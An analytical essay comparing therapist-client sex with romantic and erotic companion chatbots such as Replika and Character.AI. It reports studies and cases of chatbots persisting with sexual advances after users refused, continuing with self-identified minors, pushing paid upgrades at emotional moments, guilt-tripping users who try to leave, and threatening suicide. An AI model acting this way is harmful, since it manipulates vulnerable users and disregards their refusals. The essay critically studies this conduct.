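The therapists' rule is better defended as a restriction on the therapist than by the claim that clients cannot consent. A rule against accepting gifts restricts a judge in the same way, however gladly somebody offers one. The therapists' rule allows no exceptions because the therapist would have to decide which clients were competent to consent, and Gabbard's cases show how easily he could deceive himself. As a result, some clients lose a relationship that might have gone well.

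If the ban on sex with clients depends on what a therapist owes his client, as this defence holds, then the ban gives no reason to think that a lonely chatbot user is incapable of choosing an erotic scene.

### How clients felt during the affair and afterwards

Clients who consent often enjoy the affair, at least for a while. In *Constructions of therapist-client sex* (2005), Somer and Nachmani analysed the accounts of 24 former patients, some of whom remembered the affair as a romance and others as abuse. Those who remembered a romance had felt better during the affair and thought more highly of the therapist and the treatment. These differences were gone in both of the later periods the researchers asked about, and wellbeing had worsened in both groups. Somer and Nachmani suggest that seeing the affair as a romance protected people from distress for a time.

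Earlier interview studies had similar findings. Somer and Saadon (1999), in *Therapist-client sex*, found that many former clients had felt pleasure during the affair but later thought it hurtful or exploitative. Most of the therapists were reputable psychologists who worked alone, and they had crossed boundaries gradually. In *Women sexually victimized in psychotherapy speak out* (2007), 23 women described feeling dependent and powerless, but also chosen and in control of the therapist, and they reported lasting emotional harm.

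These three studies are small and rely on people's recollections. All have links to the University of Haifa, so some people may have taken part in more than one. They show that a happy affair with a therapist can end badly, but not how often this happens. A client's happiness during the affair is therefore weak evidence that she is safe, and some of the harm may come only when the relationship ends. Freud noticed that a patient in love may lose interest in her symptoms and declare herself well, which a therapist could easily mistake for a cure.

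Later regret isn't proof of harm either. A person may come to see an affair differently because it ended, because a new therapist called it abuse, or because she now disapproves of what she did. Many people regret a marriage that did them no lasting damage. Somer and Nachmani's result is somewhat better evidence, because it concerns how people were doing rather than what they thought of the affair. But they compared romance with abuse, not with ordinary love affairs, which also leave people unhappy when they end.

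Both cautions apply to chatbots. Some users praise their chatbot romances and others regret them. Researchers would have to measure users' wellbeing before, during and after a chatbot romance to find out who is right.

### Whether attachment to a chatbot is transference

A user could redirect old feelings on to a chatbot. When Holohan and Fiske wrote in 2021, nobody had studied such transference in therapy with AI, and they had only anecdotes. One user of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, loved it and was delighted that it had "remembered" to check in, though the check-ins were routine. Holohan and Fiske also imagine a patient who feels safe with a chatbot because it does not judge her, but does not take it seriously because her mother, whose authority she accepts, was always judging.

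But a user may also love a chatbot simply because it is kind to him every evening, not because he has transferred feelings about his father or former wife on to it. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* treats the emotions people project on to generative AI as related to classical transference but distinct from it. *Beyond humanism* suggests that transference is most useful for understanding chatbots presented as therapists.

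Consent depends less on what the feeling is called than on who encourages it and why. Freud knew of doctors who urged patients to "go ahead and fall in love with the doctor" so that treatment would progress, and he could hardly imagine anything more senseless. Companion apps that sell romance do something similar. Freud also rejected a compromise in which the doctor declares his love but avoids physical contact, because treatment depends on truthfulness. A chatbot romance closely resembles that compromise, since the chatbot declares love and has no body.

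Freud objected to an analyst returning a patient's love or offering a substitute for it because either would spoil the treatment. A user who chose a lover from a menu is not in treatment, so she has none to spoil, and she is entitled to a substitute for love if she wants one. Freud's objection does apply to a user who believes that the persona is a psychiatrist, because that user thinks she is being treated.

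### Dependence and distress in adult users

The man who installed an app after his divorce may come to need it, as some heavy users do. Norberg needed Wynrib because he controlled her supply of the drug, and the company likewise controls the chatbot. But the company doesn't ordinarily make sex a condition of using the chatbot. If the man can ignore the flirting and keep talking about his divorce, he is much freer than Norberg was.

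He would be less free if the chatbot kept returning to sex whenever he wanted comfort, because he could get comfort only by putting up with the sex. Some people have described this. One reviewer had set Replika up as a friend, and it sent "romantic selfies" while the reviewer was upset about a boyfriend.

Distress is a weaker reason to discount a user's consent than a client's. We let adults drink, gamble, read erotica and use dating apps when they are distressed. A man distressed by his divorce can still choose to ask for a sexual scene, but a company that knows about the divorce has a reason not to suggest one and to make it easy for him to change his mind.

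### What memory and agreeable replies do to a choice

An app that has saved details of the man's divorce can mention them in a declaration of love. He cannot see which facts the app sent to the model or how they shaped the reply. In this respect he is like the client whose therapist uses her secrets to seduce her. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) recommends protecting users' data against exploitation, manipulation and blackmail.

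No study appears to have tested whether people are more likely to accept a sexual scene when a chatbot stores what they tell it. Older complaints about Replika suggest that its memory was too poor to tailor its advances to users. One reviewer had told the chatbot about a boyfriend and asked only for friendship, but it "talked dirty" on the second day. An app with a better memory might be more persuasive, or it might remember such details and avoid sexual talk.

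When two people flirt, one may hesitate, which gives the other a moment to think, but a companion chatbot usually goes along with whatever the user proposes. If a divorced man writes that they were meant for each other, it will probably agree, and he may treat this as a second opinion though it largely repeats his own. The replies do not force him, since he can stop whenever he likes, but they can give him a false idea of what he has chosen.

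For that reason, *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* holds that users should know that an AI system has no consciousness or sexual desire. On Dougherty's view, whether a user knows this could decide whether his consent is valid. A man who knows that the chatbot doesn't desire him and enjoys the scene anyway has not been deceived. But if a user takes part only because he believes that the chatbot wants him, the missing desire is a dealbreaker, and his consent may be invalid even if he never complains. This is a problem for a company that encourages the belief.

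### Choosing a product and refusing it

Consenting to sex with a person gives that person access to one's body. Starting an erotic scene with a chatbot gives nobody that access, so the user's decision is more like buying an erotic novel. Shen and colleagues found people using chatbots as a substitute for pornography. Booksellers don't ask whether a customer is infatuated or lonely before selling her an erotic novel, and it's hard to see why a chatbot that writes the same scenes for an adult should need a higher standard of consent.

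However, a chatbot writes the scene as it goes along, unlike a novel, which is finished before anyone buys it. A user who picks a romantic partner from a menu has therefore not agreed to everything the chatbot may produce. She needs to be able to refuse a particular turn in the story, and the chatbot has to respond to the refusal.

Replika often failed to do this, according to its users. For *AI-induced sexual harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 Google Play Store reviews of the app, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They discarded very short and very long reviews and used software to pick out 35,105 negative ones. A language model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour, and human readers rejected 240, which left 800.

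In 177 of the 800 reviews (22%), users complained that the chatbot persisted with its advances, often after they had objected. Some had written "no" or "stop" several times. In 106 reviews, it had sent unwanted sexual pictures or asked for photographs. In 85, the app's safeguards had failed, and the advances continued after users had marked replies as bad or chosen a setting such as friend or brother. One reviewer who had paid for the romantic partner setting complained that the chatbot "assaults" its user in role-play.

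The 800 cases come only from negative reviews, so they can't show how many users had such experiences. Complaints of this kind stayed below 3% of reviews every month and fell sharply after Luka restricted sexual features in early 2023. But people writing short app store reviews may not mention everything that happened, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

These reviews support a stronger complaint than any argument that the user's consent is invalid. Regardless of whether a lonely adult's consent is valid, a refusal is clear, and a company can design its chatbot to stop when the user says no. Continuing anyway is less serious than sexual assault, because the chatbot cannot touch the user, who can close the app. But it is still unwanted sexual attention, and it may come from the character the user had been confiding in.

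### Teenagers

The case for protecting minors does not depend on the comparison with therapists. Rees and Ichikawa describe a 15-year-old girl who eagerly pursues a relationship with a 22-year-old man and arranges for her parents to be out. They think he wrongs her even though she wants the relationship. They point out that Canada's Criminal Code does not allow the accused to use the consent of someone under 16 as a defence, but it also does not declare people under 16 incapable of consent.

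Laws about sexual contact between people do not automatically cover a chatbot. The reason behind them still applies, because adults run the company that provides the chatbot, and they should not treat a 14-year-old's enthusiasm as permission to give him one that plays the role of his lover.

The best-known case is Megan Garcia's 2024 lawsuit over the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) reports that in his last moments he messaged a chatbot that allegedly encouraged him to "come home". A model playing a lover could produce that phrase as part of the romance, but a boy thinking of suicide might take it to mean something quite different.

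The parties settled in January 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*, but the settlement does not establish that the allegations were true. One boy's death also cannot show how romantic characters affect teenagers in general.

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the company the same month. According to WKMS's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth*, his complaint alleges that the platform exposed minors to sexual conduct or exploitation, that chatbots posing as mental-health professionals gave them advice, and that thousands of Kentuckians under 18 use the platform.

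The state had blacked out many of the details, but it filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026. The examples The Straits Times reported from that version concern cruelty and encouragement of self-harm rather than sex. In one, a chatbot allegedly insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance, and it recommended starvation. The circumstances of these conversations are unclear, and the filing does not give every user's age, though the state alleges that some were children. The company has said it prioritises its users' safety, and Google says it had no part in developing the products.

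Character.AI responded to the original complaint by citing the limit it announced in October 2025, which stops US users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. Kentucky's newly published examples date from 2025, so they provide little evidence of how well the limit works. The limit can protect only teenagers whom the company identifies as under 18.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) cover a wider range of young people's experiences in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. They started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and analysed 3,930 that a language model had classified as probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 5% of the model's attributions to teenagers were wrong, though nobody could check the writers' real ages.

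Some of these users could not make a chatbot stop. One told the chatbot to stop, and it replied that it would go on. During a role-play that had turned flirtatious, another said they were underage, and the sexual language continued. A third had set up a character as a parent, but it kept making the relationship sexual. Users sometimes edited the chatbot's messages to remove unwanted advances.

Namvarpour and colleagues do not report how many refusals the chatbots ignored. They placed 801 posts under a broader theme, which covers romantic, sexual and gender stereotypes that chatbots imposed on users, but it includes characters that got someone's gender wrong. The researchers worry that a chatbot that ignores a refusal may teach teenagers that consent is negotiable. That is plausible, and more worrying for a 14-year-old with no other experience of romance than for an adult, but they did not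 measure what anyone learned.

The same posts also describe benefits. Practising with a chatbot gave one person the confidence to tell a crush how they felt, and another worked out what they did and did not want from a relationship. Some posters objected when platforms banned minors entirely, because they had used the apps for comfort or to manage their mental health. One of them proposed that companies block sexual material for younger users and set sensible limits on the rest.

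## Whose interests the sexual interaction serves

A therapist who has sex with a client gets something he wants out of sessions that should be for her. Even if he promised her nothing and she agreed freely, she could still complain that he used her. That complaint can refer to exploitation, which is taking unfair advantage of someone's vulnerability, or to role reversal, in which the client comes to serve the therapist's needs.

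Exploitation does not require trust. A plumber who charges a stranger five times the usual price because her kitchen is flooding exploits her, even though she is better off for having called him. He does not betray her, because he never agreed to act in her interest. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can be exploitative even when both sides agree to it and gain from it. A therapy client is vulnerable because she is distressed and needs help. If her therapist exploits this for sex, she may lose money and months of proper treatment, and feel humiliated when she realises why he was so attentive.

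Role reversal can happen without sex or secrecy. Suppose a therapist talks about his own divorce every week, and his client comforts him. He hides nothing and she does not mind. But he is not treating the panic attacks she came to him for, and she may learn to expect care only when she gives it. Pope thinks clients carry this pattern into the rest of their lives.

Both ideas could apply to companion apps whose makers have promised very little. Luka's slogans may be too vague for ignoring them to count as betrayal, but a company can still exploit a customer it has promised nothing except the product.

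### What takes the place of the therapist's desire

A chatbot gets nothing from an erotic scene, but the company that runs it may. Critics of the apps propose a route from the company's income to the user's injury:

1. The company earns more when users stay longer or pay for extras.
2. Romantic or sexual attention makes them do so.
3. People at the company know this, and they tune or price the chatbot accordingly.
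4. Some users end up worse off.

Whether a company profits from longer conversations depends on how it earns its money. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) report in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, so a longer conversation could earn those companies money directly. Replika sold premium features instead. A subscriber who talks to it all night pays no more than one who talks for ten minutes, and costs more to serve. Its maker, Luka, therefore profits from upgrades and renewals rather than from the time users spend talking.

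Therapists also have an incentive to keep clients in treatment, since a therapist in private practice loses income when a client recovers. The APA's code addresses this by requiring psychologists to end therapy once a client clearly no longer needs it, but companion apps have no equivalent rule.

A company's financial interest also differs from a therapist's sexual desire. Nobody at the company is infatuated with a particular user or asks her to keep an affair secret, and the company would benefit just as much if she renewed her subscription to play word games. But an app can send the same sexual proposition to millions of people, far more than a therapist could have affairs with.

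### What Luka sold, and what critics infer

Luka made sex part of its product. Replika's paid version unlocked sexting until early 2023, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Replika*. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* describes social-media advertisements from late 2022 that promised "NSFW pics" and "hot roleplay". Namvarpour and colleagues, in their study of Replika reviews, reproduce advertisements from the summer of 2024 that promoted flirting, role-play and provocative selfies. Facebook's records list Replika as the payer. Luka presumably bought such advertisements because it expected sexual content to increase sales.

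It is an inference that Luka also tuned the chatbot to proposition people who had not asked for romance, and the behavior could have arisen less deliberately. In 2021 Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said that Replika ran on the company's own version of the language model GPT-2, which Luka had adjusted using user feedback. Research cited by Namvarpour and colleagues found that Replika's main users were young men. If many of them approved of flirtatious replies, the adjusted model would have flirted more with everyone, including people who wanted a friend.

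A model may drift into flirtation without anyone intending it, but the pictures are harder to explain this way because someone had to build the feature that blurs them and asks for payment to reveal them. An update log compiled by users records that Luka enabled erotic selfies for female avatars around September 2022 and for male avatars that December. Complaints about sexual harassment surged at the first change and reached their highest share of reviews at the second.

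### Advances followed by a price

Namvarpour and colleagues found 800 harassment complaints among 35,105 negative reviews. Some described advances that continued after a refusal. In 93 of the complaints, users said the app had used sexual content to sell them something. Typically, the chatbot started a romantic or sexual conversation and the app then asked for a subscription to continue it. Some reviewers compared this to prostitution.

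In 79 reviews, users complained of sexual behaviour from the chatbot near the start of a conversation. In one, the chatbot claimed at the seventh message to have missed the user and prompted them to view blurred lingerie pictures.

An app that makes an offer at the seventh message has very little information about the user, so it is probably making the same sales pitch to everyone, whereas a therapist may seduce a client he has studied for months. Lonely people may be more likely to accept the app's offer, but the app has not selected them for their loneliness.

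Other reviewers had already begun to confide in the chatbot. In 24 reviews, its sexual behaviour had interfered with the support they wanted. One person was discussing personal problems without trouble until the chatbot suggested sending sexy pictures. Another was asking what they called important questions when the pictures arrived with a prompt to subscribe. A third could not mention a partly sexual problem because the app treated the subject as premium content.

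The 800 complaints make up 2.3% of the negative reviews, and the 93 about selling make up 0.3%. Neither figure is a rate among users. The count of 800 may be too low, because human readers checked only the reviews that a language model had flagged. Of the 800 complaints, 22% described persistent advances. *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, Drexel University's press release about the study, misreports this as 22% "of users" experiencing persistent disregard for their boundaries.

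These reviews are also better evidence of failed sales than of successful ones. Someone who bought the pictures and later regretted it might be too embarrassed to write a review, and someone who enjoyed them would have no reason to complain.

### Replies that delay a goodbye

When a user tries to leave, the company's interest in keeping the conversation going conflicts openly with what the user wants. To test how companion apps respond, De Freitas and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the app's reply.

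On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies (37.4%) applied some form of emotional pressure. The share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a commercial one. No human users took part in this test, although the paper's abstract describes the goodbyes as "real".

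Flourish shows that a company can avoid these replies. The profit motive alone does not explain the differences among the other five apps. Chai carried advertisements and sold extras, as PolyBuzz did, yet produced less than a quarter as many manipulative replies. The choice of characters may be part of the reason. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers used popular characters that appeared on the screen, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will probably object when someone leaves.

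To test whether the pressure works, the researchers asked 1,161 adults to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply was worded differently in the two experiments.

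| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Protests that the user has not answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
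| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The promise of one more thing worked best because it made people curious, and it did not make them want to quit. Of the five replies, the needy one kept people for the shortest time and greatly increased their intention to quit. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Many were being polite, and about three-quarters of the participants in 250 conversations that the researchers read closely repeated that they were leaving.

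These results complicate the idea that companies make chatbots plead because it is profitable. A company that followed this evidence would make its chatbots mysterious rather than needy. Yet about a fifth of the manipulative replies in the test of real apps implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Some of these replies may occur because language models imitate clingy lovers in fiction, rather than because of a commercial plan.

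Users who are attached to a chatbot might respond differently. The participants were paid, had known the chatbot for at most fifteen minutes, and lost a minute or two by staying. A follow-up found that the curiosity reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, but neither is comparable to months of romance, after which a plea might cause real guilt.

### Companions that plead, accuse and threaten

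Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, studied people who had such attachments. They interviewed 16 young adults who were, or had been, in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and most of these also shared parts of their chats. Some of the companions demanded a good deal of care:

- One woman's companion on the Chinese app Maoxiang asked her over and over whether she really loved him. He also accused her of interest in a male student who sat next to her in an imaginary lecture.
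- A man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.
- A woman tried to leave a possessive boyfriend on Character.AI, and the character threatened to kill himself. This frightened her so much that she was afraid to try another AI relationship.
- Another woman's companion blocked her when they quarrelled. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and she then had to pay for more.

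Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design AI companions to retain users. The quarrels that ended at a paywall fit this conclusion best, because the company earned money when users repaired the relationship. But the limit on free messages applied to all conversations, so it does not prove that anyone at the company wrote the quarrels to use up those messages.

The other cases are weaker evidence of a commercial design. ChatGPT is a general assistant, and its anxious reply may be typical of a language model playing a partner. Another user created the character who threatened suicide, basing him on a character in a book who had a mental illness, and may have wanted that sort of drama. The company is still responsible for letting the character threaten suicide when a real person wanted to leave, whether or not the company gained anything.

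Chen and Hiniker relied on users' accounts and the excerpts users chose to share, and did not have the companies' instructions to their models. They recruited the 16 participants on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached some who had posted publicly about their relationships, so the group may have had more dramatic experiences than most users.

### Whether an invented need can reverse the roles

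The woman on Maoxiang kept swearing that she loved her companion, but he kept saying he doubted it, and she came to think that he might need companionship more than she did. The man who was tired of studying had wanted sympathy, but he immediately asked his companion what was worrying it. A chatbot can therefore lead people to look after it even though it has no needs, as Laestadius and colleagues also found in their earlier study of Replika.

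Looking after a fictional character isn't harmful in itself. People enjoy virtual pets, and one longtime Replika user recalled that Luka originally promoted the app as something similar. Friends and lovers also comfort each other, so a user who wanted a friend or partner might reasonably expect to give some care as well as receive it.

Meeting a chatbot's invented need, unlike meeting a friend's, makes nobody feel better. A friend's worry may ease after reassurance, but a chatbot set up as an insecure lover can produce the same worry every morning because its persona and the saved conversation make that reply likely. The user may spend hours reassuring it and get less comfort than they came for.

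The case most like therapy would be a user who believed the persona was a therapist, came for help and ended up comforting him. Chen and Hiniker describe no such case. Apparently no study has measured whether caring for a needy chatbot leaves people worse off, so the evidence that users end up in the caring role is stronger than the evidence that this harms them.

### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

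On 28 January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Luka, the maker of Replika. The FTC enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Adam Billen of Encode said Replika is "engineered to exploit users for their time, money, and personal data".

According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), Luka's advertisements promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence and used testimonials from people who did not exist. The groups also argue that Luka led users into unhealthy attachments by making the chatbot as humanlike as possible.

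Chow (2025), in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*, reports allegations that the chatbot sent blurred "romantic" pictures that opened an offer of the premium version when users clicked on them, and that it sent messages about upgrading at especially emotional or sexual points in a conversation. Reviewers and researchers have independently described the blurred pictures. The claim about timing is more serious but less well supported, because prompts sent at random would also sometimes reach people at such moments.

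Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment. His article does include Kuyda's response to earlier criticisms, in which she told the *Washington Post* in 2024 that nobody could account for everything people say in a chat and that the technology had improved greatly. This reasonably explains a stray sexual reply, but not a blurred picture offered for a price, which is a feature of the app.

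American regulators have acted against the use of faked desire to sell subscriptions. Chen and Hiniker cite an FTC order against Match Group, a dating company that had sent people notices of romantic interest to get them to subscribe. Orrick (2025) reports that in 2025 the government accused another company of fabricating provocative messages that seemed to come from users' social-media contacts. That company charged $8.99 or $9.99 a week and promised to reveal who had sent the messages.

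In both cases, customers could believe that a real person was interested in them. Most Replika users know that software sent the picture, so it would be harder to show that the picture deceived them. The allegations about false testimonials and health claims fit existing law more easily, but they have less to do with sex.

### Selling people what they want

One view is that companies don't exploit people merely by selling them something they want, so a company that charges for an enjoyable erotic scene serves its own interests by serving the user's. Andrew Ferguson made a related point about targeted advertising a few months before he became the FTC's chairman in January 2025. Chow quotes him as saying that regulators should avoid "creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses".

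The objection holds for a user who pays willingly and knows what he is buying. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study had used Replika and Nomi, and was drawn to Kindroid because it let him create explicit images. He had compared the products and could switch again. Kindroid profits from his desire, but it does not take unfair advantage of him, even if he is lonely.

Another participant thought his companion was worth $40 because it helped his mental health. He felt understood partly because the companion claimed that it was autistic too and that its family seemed to hate it for being so. If he treated this as fiction, he had bought a comforting story at a price he accepted. But if he believed it, he was paying for sympathy from someone who did not exist, and his satisfaction would not make the sale fair.

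The objection is much weaker when an app propositions someone in distress. Suppose the divorced man writes late one night that he can't sleep, and the app sends a blurred picture and an offer to upgrade. He did not ask for the picture and is in a poor state to decide whether he wants it, and the offer interrupts the comfort he came for. If the company uses his distress to make the sale, it exploits him, even if he enjoys the picture.

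Whether the company uses his distress depends on what triggers the upgrade offer. If the app sends one after every twenty messages, some offers will reach distressed users by chance, and the company is careless. If it sends them because a conversation has become emotional, the company profits from the distress by design. Luka could settle the question by publishing its rules for upgrade prompts. An outside researcher could also test this by running calm and distressed versions of the same conversation many times and counting the offers in each.

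## Harm when the company changes or removes the partner

Therapy is meant to end, and the APA's code sets out how. Under Standard 10.10, psychologists should end treatment when a client no longer needs it, or when it is unlikely to help her or is making her worse. They should normally discuss the ending with her first and suggest other therapists if she needs one. Under another standard, they are expected to plan for interruptions such as their own illness or relocation. A therapist who drops a client in the middle of treatment may face a malpractice claim for abandonment.

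A client whose therapist has had sex with her is unlikely to get such an ending. When the affair stops, she loses a lover and usually also the therapist she would have told about a painful break-up. If she kept the affair secret, her friends may not know that she has lost anybody. Even a therapist who stops the sex, as he must, can hurt her badly by doing so. Few of the patients in Pope and Vetter's survey had married the therapist, so most of these affairs presumably ended. Nobody has measured how much of the harm came from the ending.

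A companion app's user can also lose a lover and a confidant at once. If the company changes the chatbot the divorced man confides in, he can't talk to the earlier version about the change. No professional code requires the company to prepare him for it.

### Replika in February 2023

On 3 February 2023 the Italian Data Protection Authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content on Replika. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that the regulator gave Luka 20 days to comply, and that the company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide. The regulator later fined Luka.

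Luka did not warn its users of the change, and they found out when they made an advance and the chatbot replied, "let's change the subject". According to *Why Replika Chatbot Stopped Flirting With Users*, a week passed before the administrator of a Facebook group reported that Luka had confirmed the change. Some subscribers received refunds. Longreads reported that users on Reddit were so distraught that moderators posted suicide-prevention resources.

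Kuyda, Luka's chief executive, defended the filters by saying that the company did not yet know how to make an unfiltered chatbot safe for everyone. According to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*, Luka had allowed romantic conversations because users said the conversations helped with loneliness and sadness. The company therefore had reason to expect that losing them would distress some users.

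One of those people was Travis Butterworth, whom Tong (2023) interviewed for Reuters in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* He had temporarily closed his leathermaking business during the pandemic and was lonely at home. He and his Replika, Lily Rose, began as friends, but the relationship quickly became romantic and then erotic, and the affair lasted three years.

On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February go back to the earlier version of their chatbot, which allowed erotic role-play. Newer users did not get this option.

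### Reactions on Reddit

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika, written in January and February 2023, and used software to classify the emotions in them. The forums received about 93 posts a day before the order, 23 of them negative, and 374 a day afterwards, 141 of them negative. The negative share rose from about 25% to 38% and stayed high for nearly a month.

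The removal itself very likely caused the reaction, rather than the time of year or the fact that the app had been updated. The researchers found that the negative share barely moved during the same weeks of 2022 and fell slightly after a Replika update in June 2023.

It is harder to say how much of the reaction was grief. De Freitas told an interviewer that people had used the language of mourning, not of customer complaints, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026). His data contain plenty of both. Posts that mentioned a refund rose from 3 to 321, while those with phrases from a list of mental-health terms rose from 4 to 63. Many users were grieving, but the software used to classify the posts overstated how many. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had classified as sad and found explicit sadness in 65, and 40 linked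 it to having lost the Replika altogether.

Kenneth Hanson and Hannah Bolthouse (2024) also analysed the Reddit discussion. Their title, *"Replika Removing Erotic Role-Play Is Like Grand Theft Auto Removing Guns or Cars"*, comes from a comparison made there. The comparison is a customer's complaint that the company has taken out the main part of a game. But Hanson and Bolthouse also found that people with free accounts thought their Replikas' personalities had changed. These users had never had erotic role-play, so they must have been missing something else.

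In *Love, Marriage, Pregnancy* (2025), Djufril, Frampton and Knobloch-Westerwick surveyed 29 people in romantic relationships with Replika. Some blamed its developer, Luka, for the change rather than the chatbot, so they could feel betrayed by the company and still love their partner. A client can't divide the blame this way when a therapist ends their affair, because the therapist is also the person she loved. A sample this small can't show how common the response was among Replika users, and people who had given up on Replika were less likely to volunteer.

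### Losing the same partner

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the grief to what they call identity discontinuity, the user's sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. Users feel this even though the app still opens and the avatar looks the same.

In two experiments, people who used companion apps imagined an update to their own companion. In the first, 320 users read either that nothing had changed or that the companion had become cold and rejected them. Some also read that they could go back to the old version. In the second, 302 users read about updates that made the companion more capable. Everyone then rated how much they would mourn the original.

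| Imagined update | Mourning (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| No change | 8 |
| No change, with the option to go back | 16 |
| Companion becomes cold | 51 |
| Companion becomes cold, with the option to go back | 39 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| No change | 14 |
| Companion understands language better | 21 |
| Companion talks to thousands more users and loves over 600 of them | 40 |

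Neither experiment mentioned the removal of sex, yet participants imagined a good deal of mourning in response to both coldness and infidelity. This suggests that many Replika users were hurt because a partner seemed to reject them, and that they might have taken losing the erotic scenes better if the chatbot had stayed affectionate. But the participants were only imagining a loss, and people are often poor at predicting how they will feel.

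The researchers also asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things. The users expected to mourn their Replika (64 out of 100) more than a favourite brand (47) but less than a pet (75). Luka's chief executive helped post this survey in the app's official forums, where the most devoted users are likely to be.

### GPT-4o and other lost companions

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a warm and flattering model, with GPT-5 as the standard model in ChatGPT. Some users had come to treat GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and they protested until OpenAI gave it back to paying customers. OpenAI retired it in February 2026. Lai (2026) argues in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* that the protests showed how closely users tied a companion's identity to one model. One user, who had named the companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

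De Freitas and his colleagues added this case to the published version of their study, which covers 54,861 Reddit posts. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) reports that the share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums and from 13% to 38% on Replika's. Replika's starting figure is about half that in the 2024 version, probably because the team now used a language model to classify the posts. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on Replika's forums and 15% on ChatGPT's also mentioned mental health.

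ChatGPT's users reacted less strongly, perhaps because OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance. But most people use ChatGPT for work or questions and had no partner to lose, so the comparison can't show whether the warning helped. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT models, disputes that GPT-5 was colder. If it is right, users may mourn a particular partner even when the replacement is just as kind.

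*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison. It lists 30 occasions between 2023 and 2026 on which a company changed or withdrew a companion, and analyses about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 of them. In the first two weeks after a change or withdrawal, the odds that a post contained anxious language rose by about 10%, and the odds of suicidal language by about 11%. These increases are small in absolute terms. If 20 in every 1,000 posts had contained suicidal language before, about 22 would afterwards, and that estimate is also compatible with no change.

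The average combines changes with very different effects. Relative to their level before the change, the odds of suicidal language were about 46% higher after a company removed something people used to keep the relationship going, such as a model or a kind of intimacy, than after changes that only made the app worse or less convenient. This estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 10% to 91%. Apart from complete losses of access, the researchers included only changes that had visibly upset users, so their results do not describe ordinary updates. They also measured the language of whole forums, which can change because different people have started to post.

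### Harm from having the relationship and harm from losing it

The therapy studies examined how clients fared after sex with a therapist, when most had been through both the affair and its end. Replika users had been having erotic scenes for months or years when Luka ended them. Their distress rose within days, and the harm they reported came from losing the sexual relationship rather than from having it.

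This doesn't show that having the partner was harmless. Satisfied users are more likely to stay in a forum about the app, so people Replika had already hurt may have been missing from the January posts. Users might also not recognize some harms until the relationship ends, as happened with the former patients who remembered their affairs with therapists as romances.

On one reading, the grief shows that the attachment was dangerous from the start, because Luka encouraged people to depend on something it could withdraw at any moment. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists vulnerability to being discontinued among the companion traits that could harm users. People can suffer this way even when they choose to leave. IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered* describes a married Danish man who ended a relationship with a character called Quinn. Quinn had begged him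 to stay, and afterwards he shook, cried and struggled to breathe.

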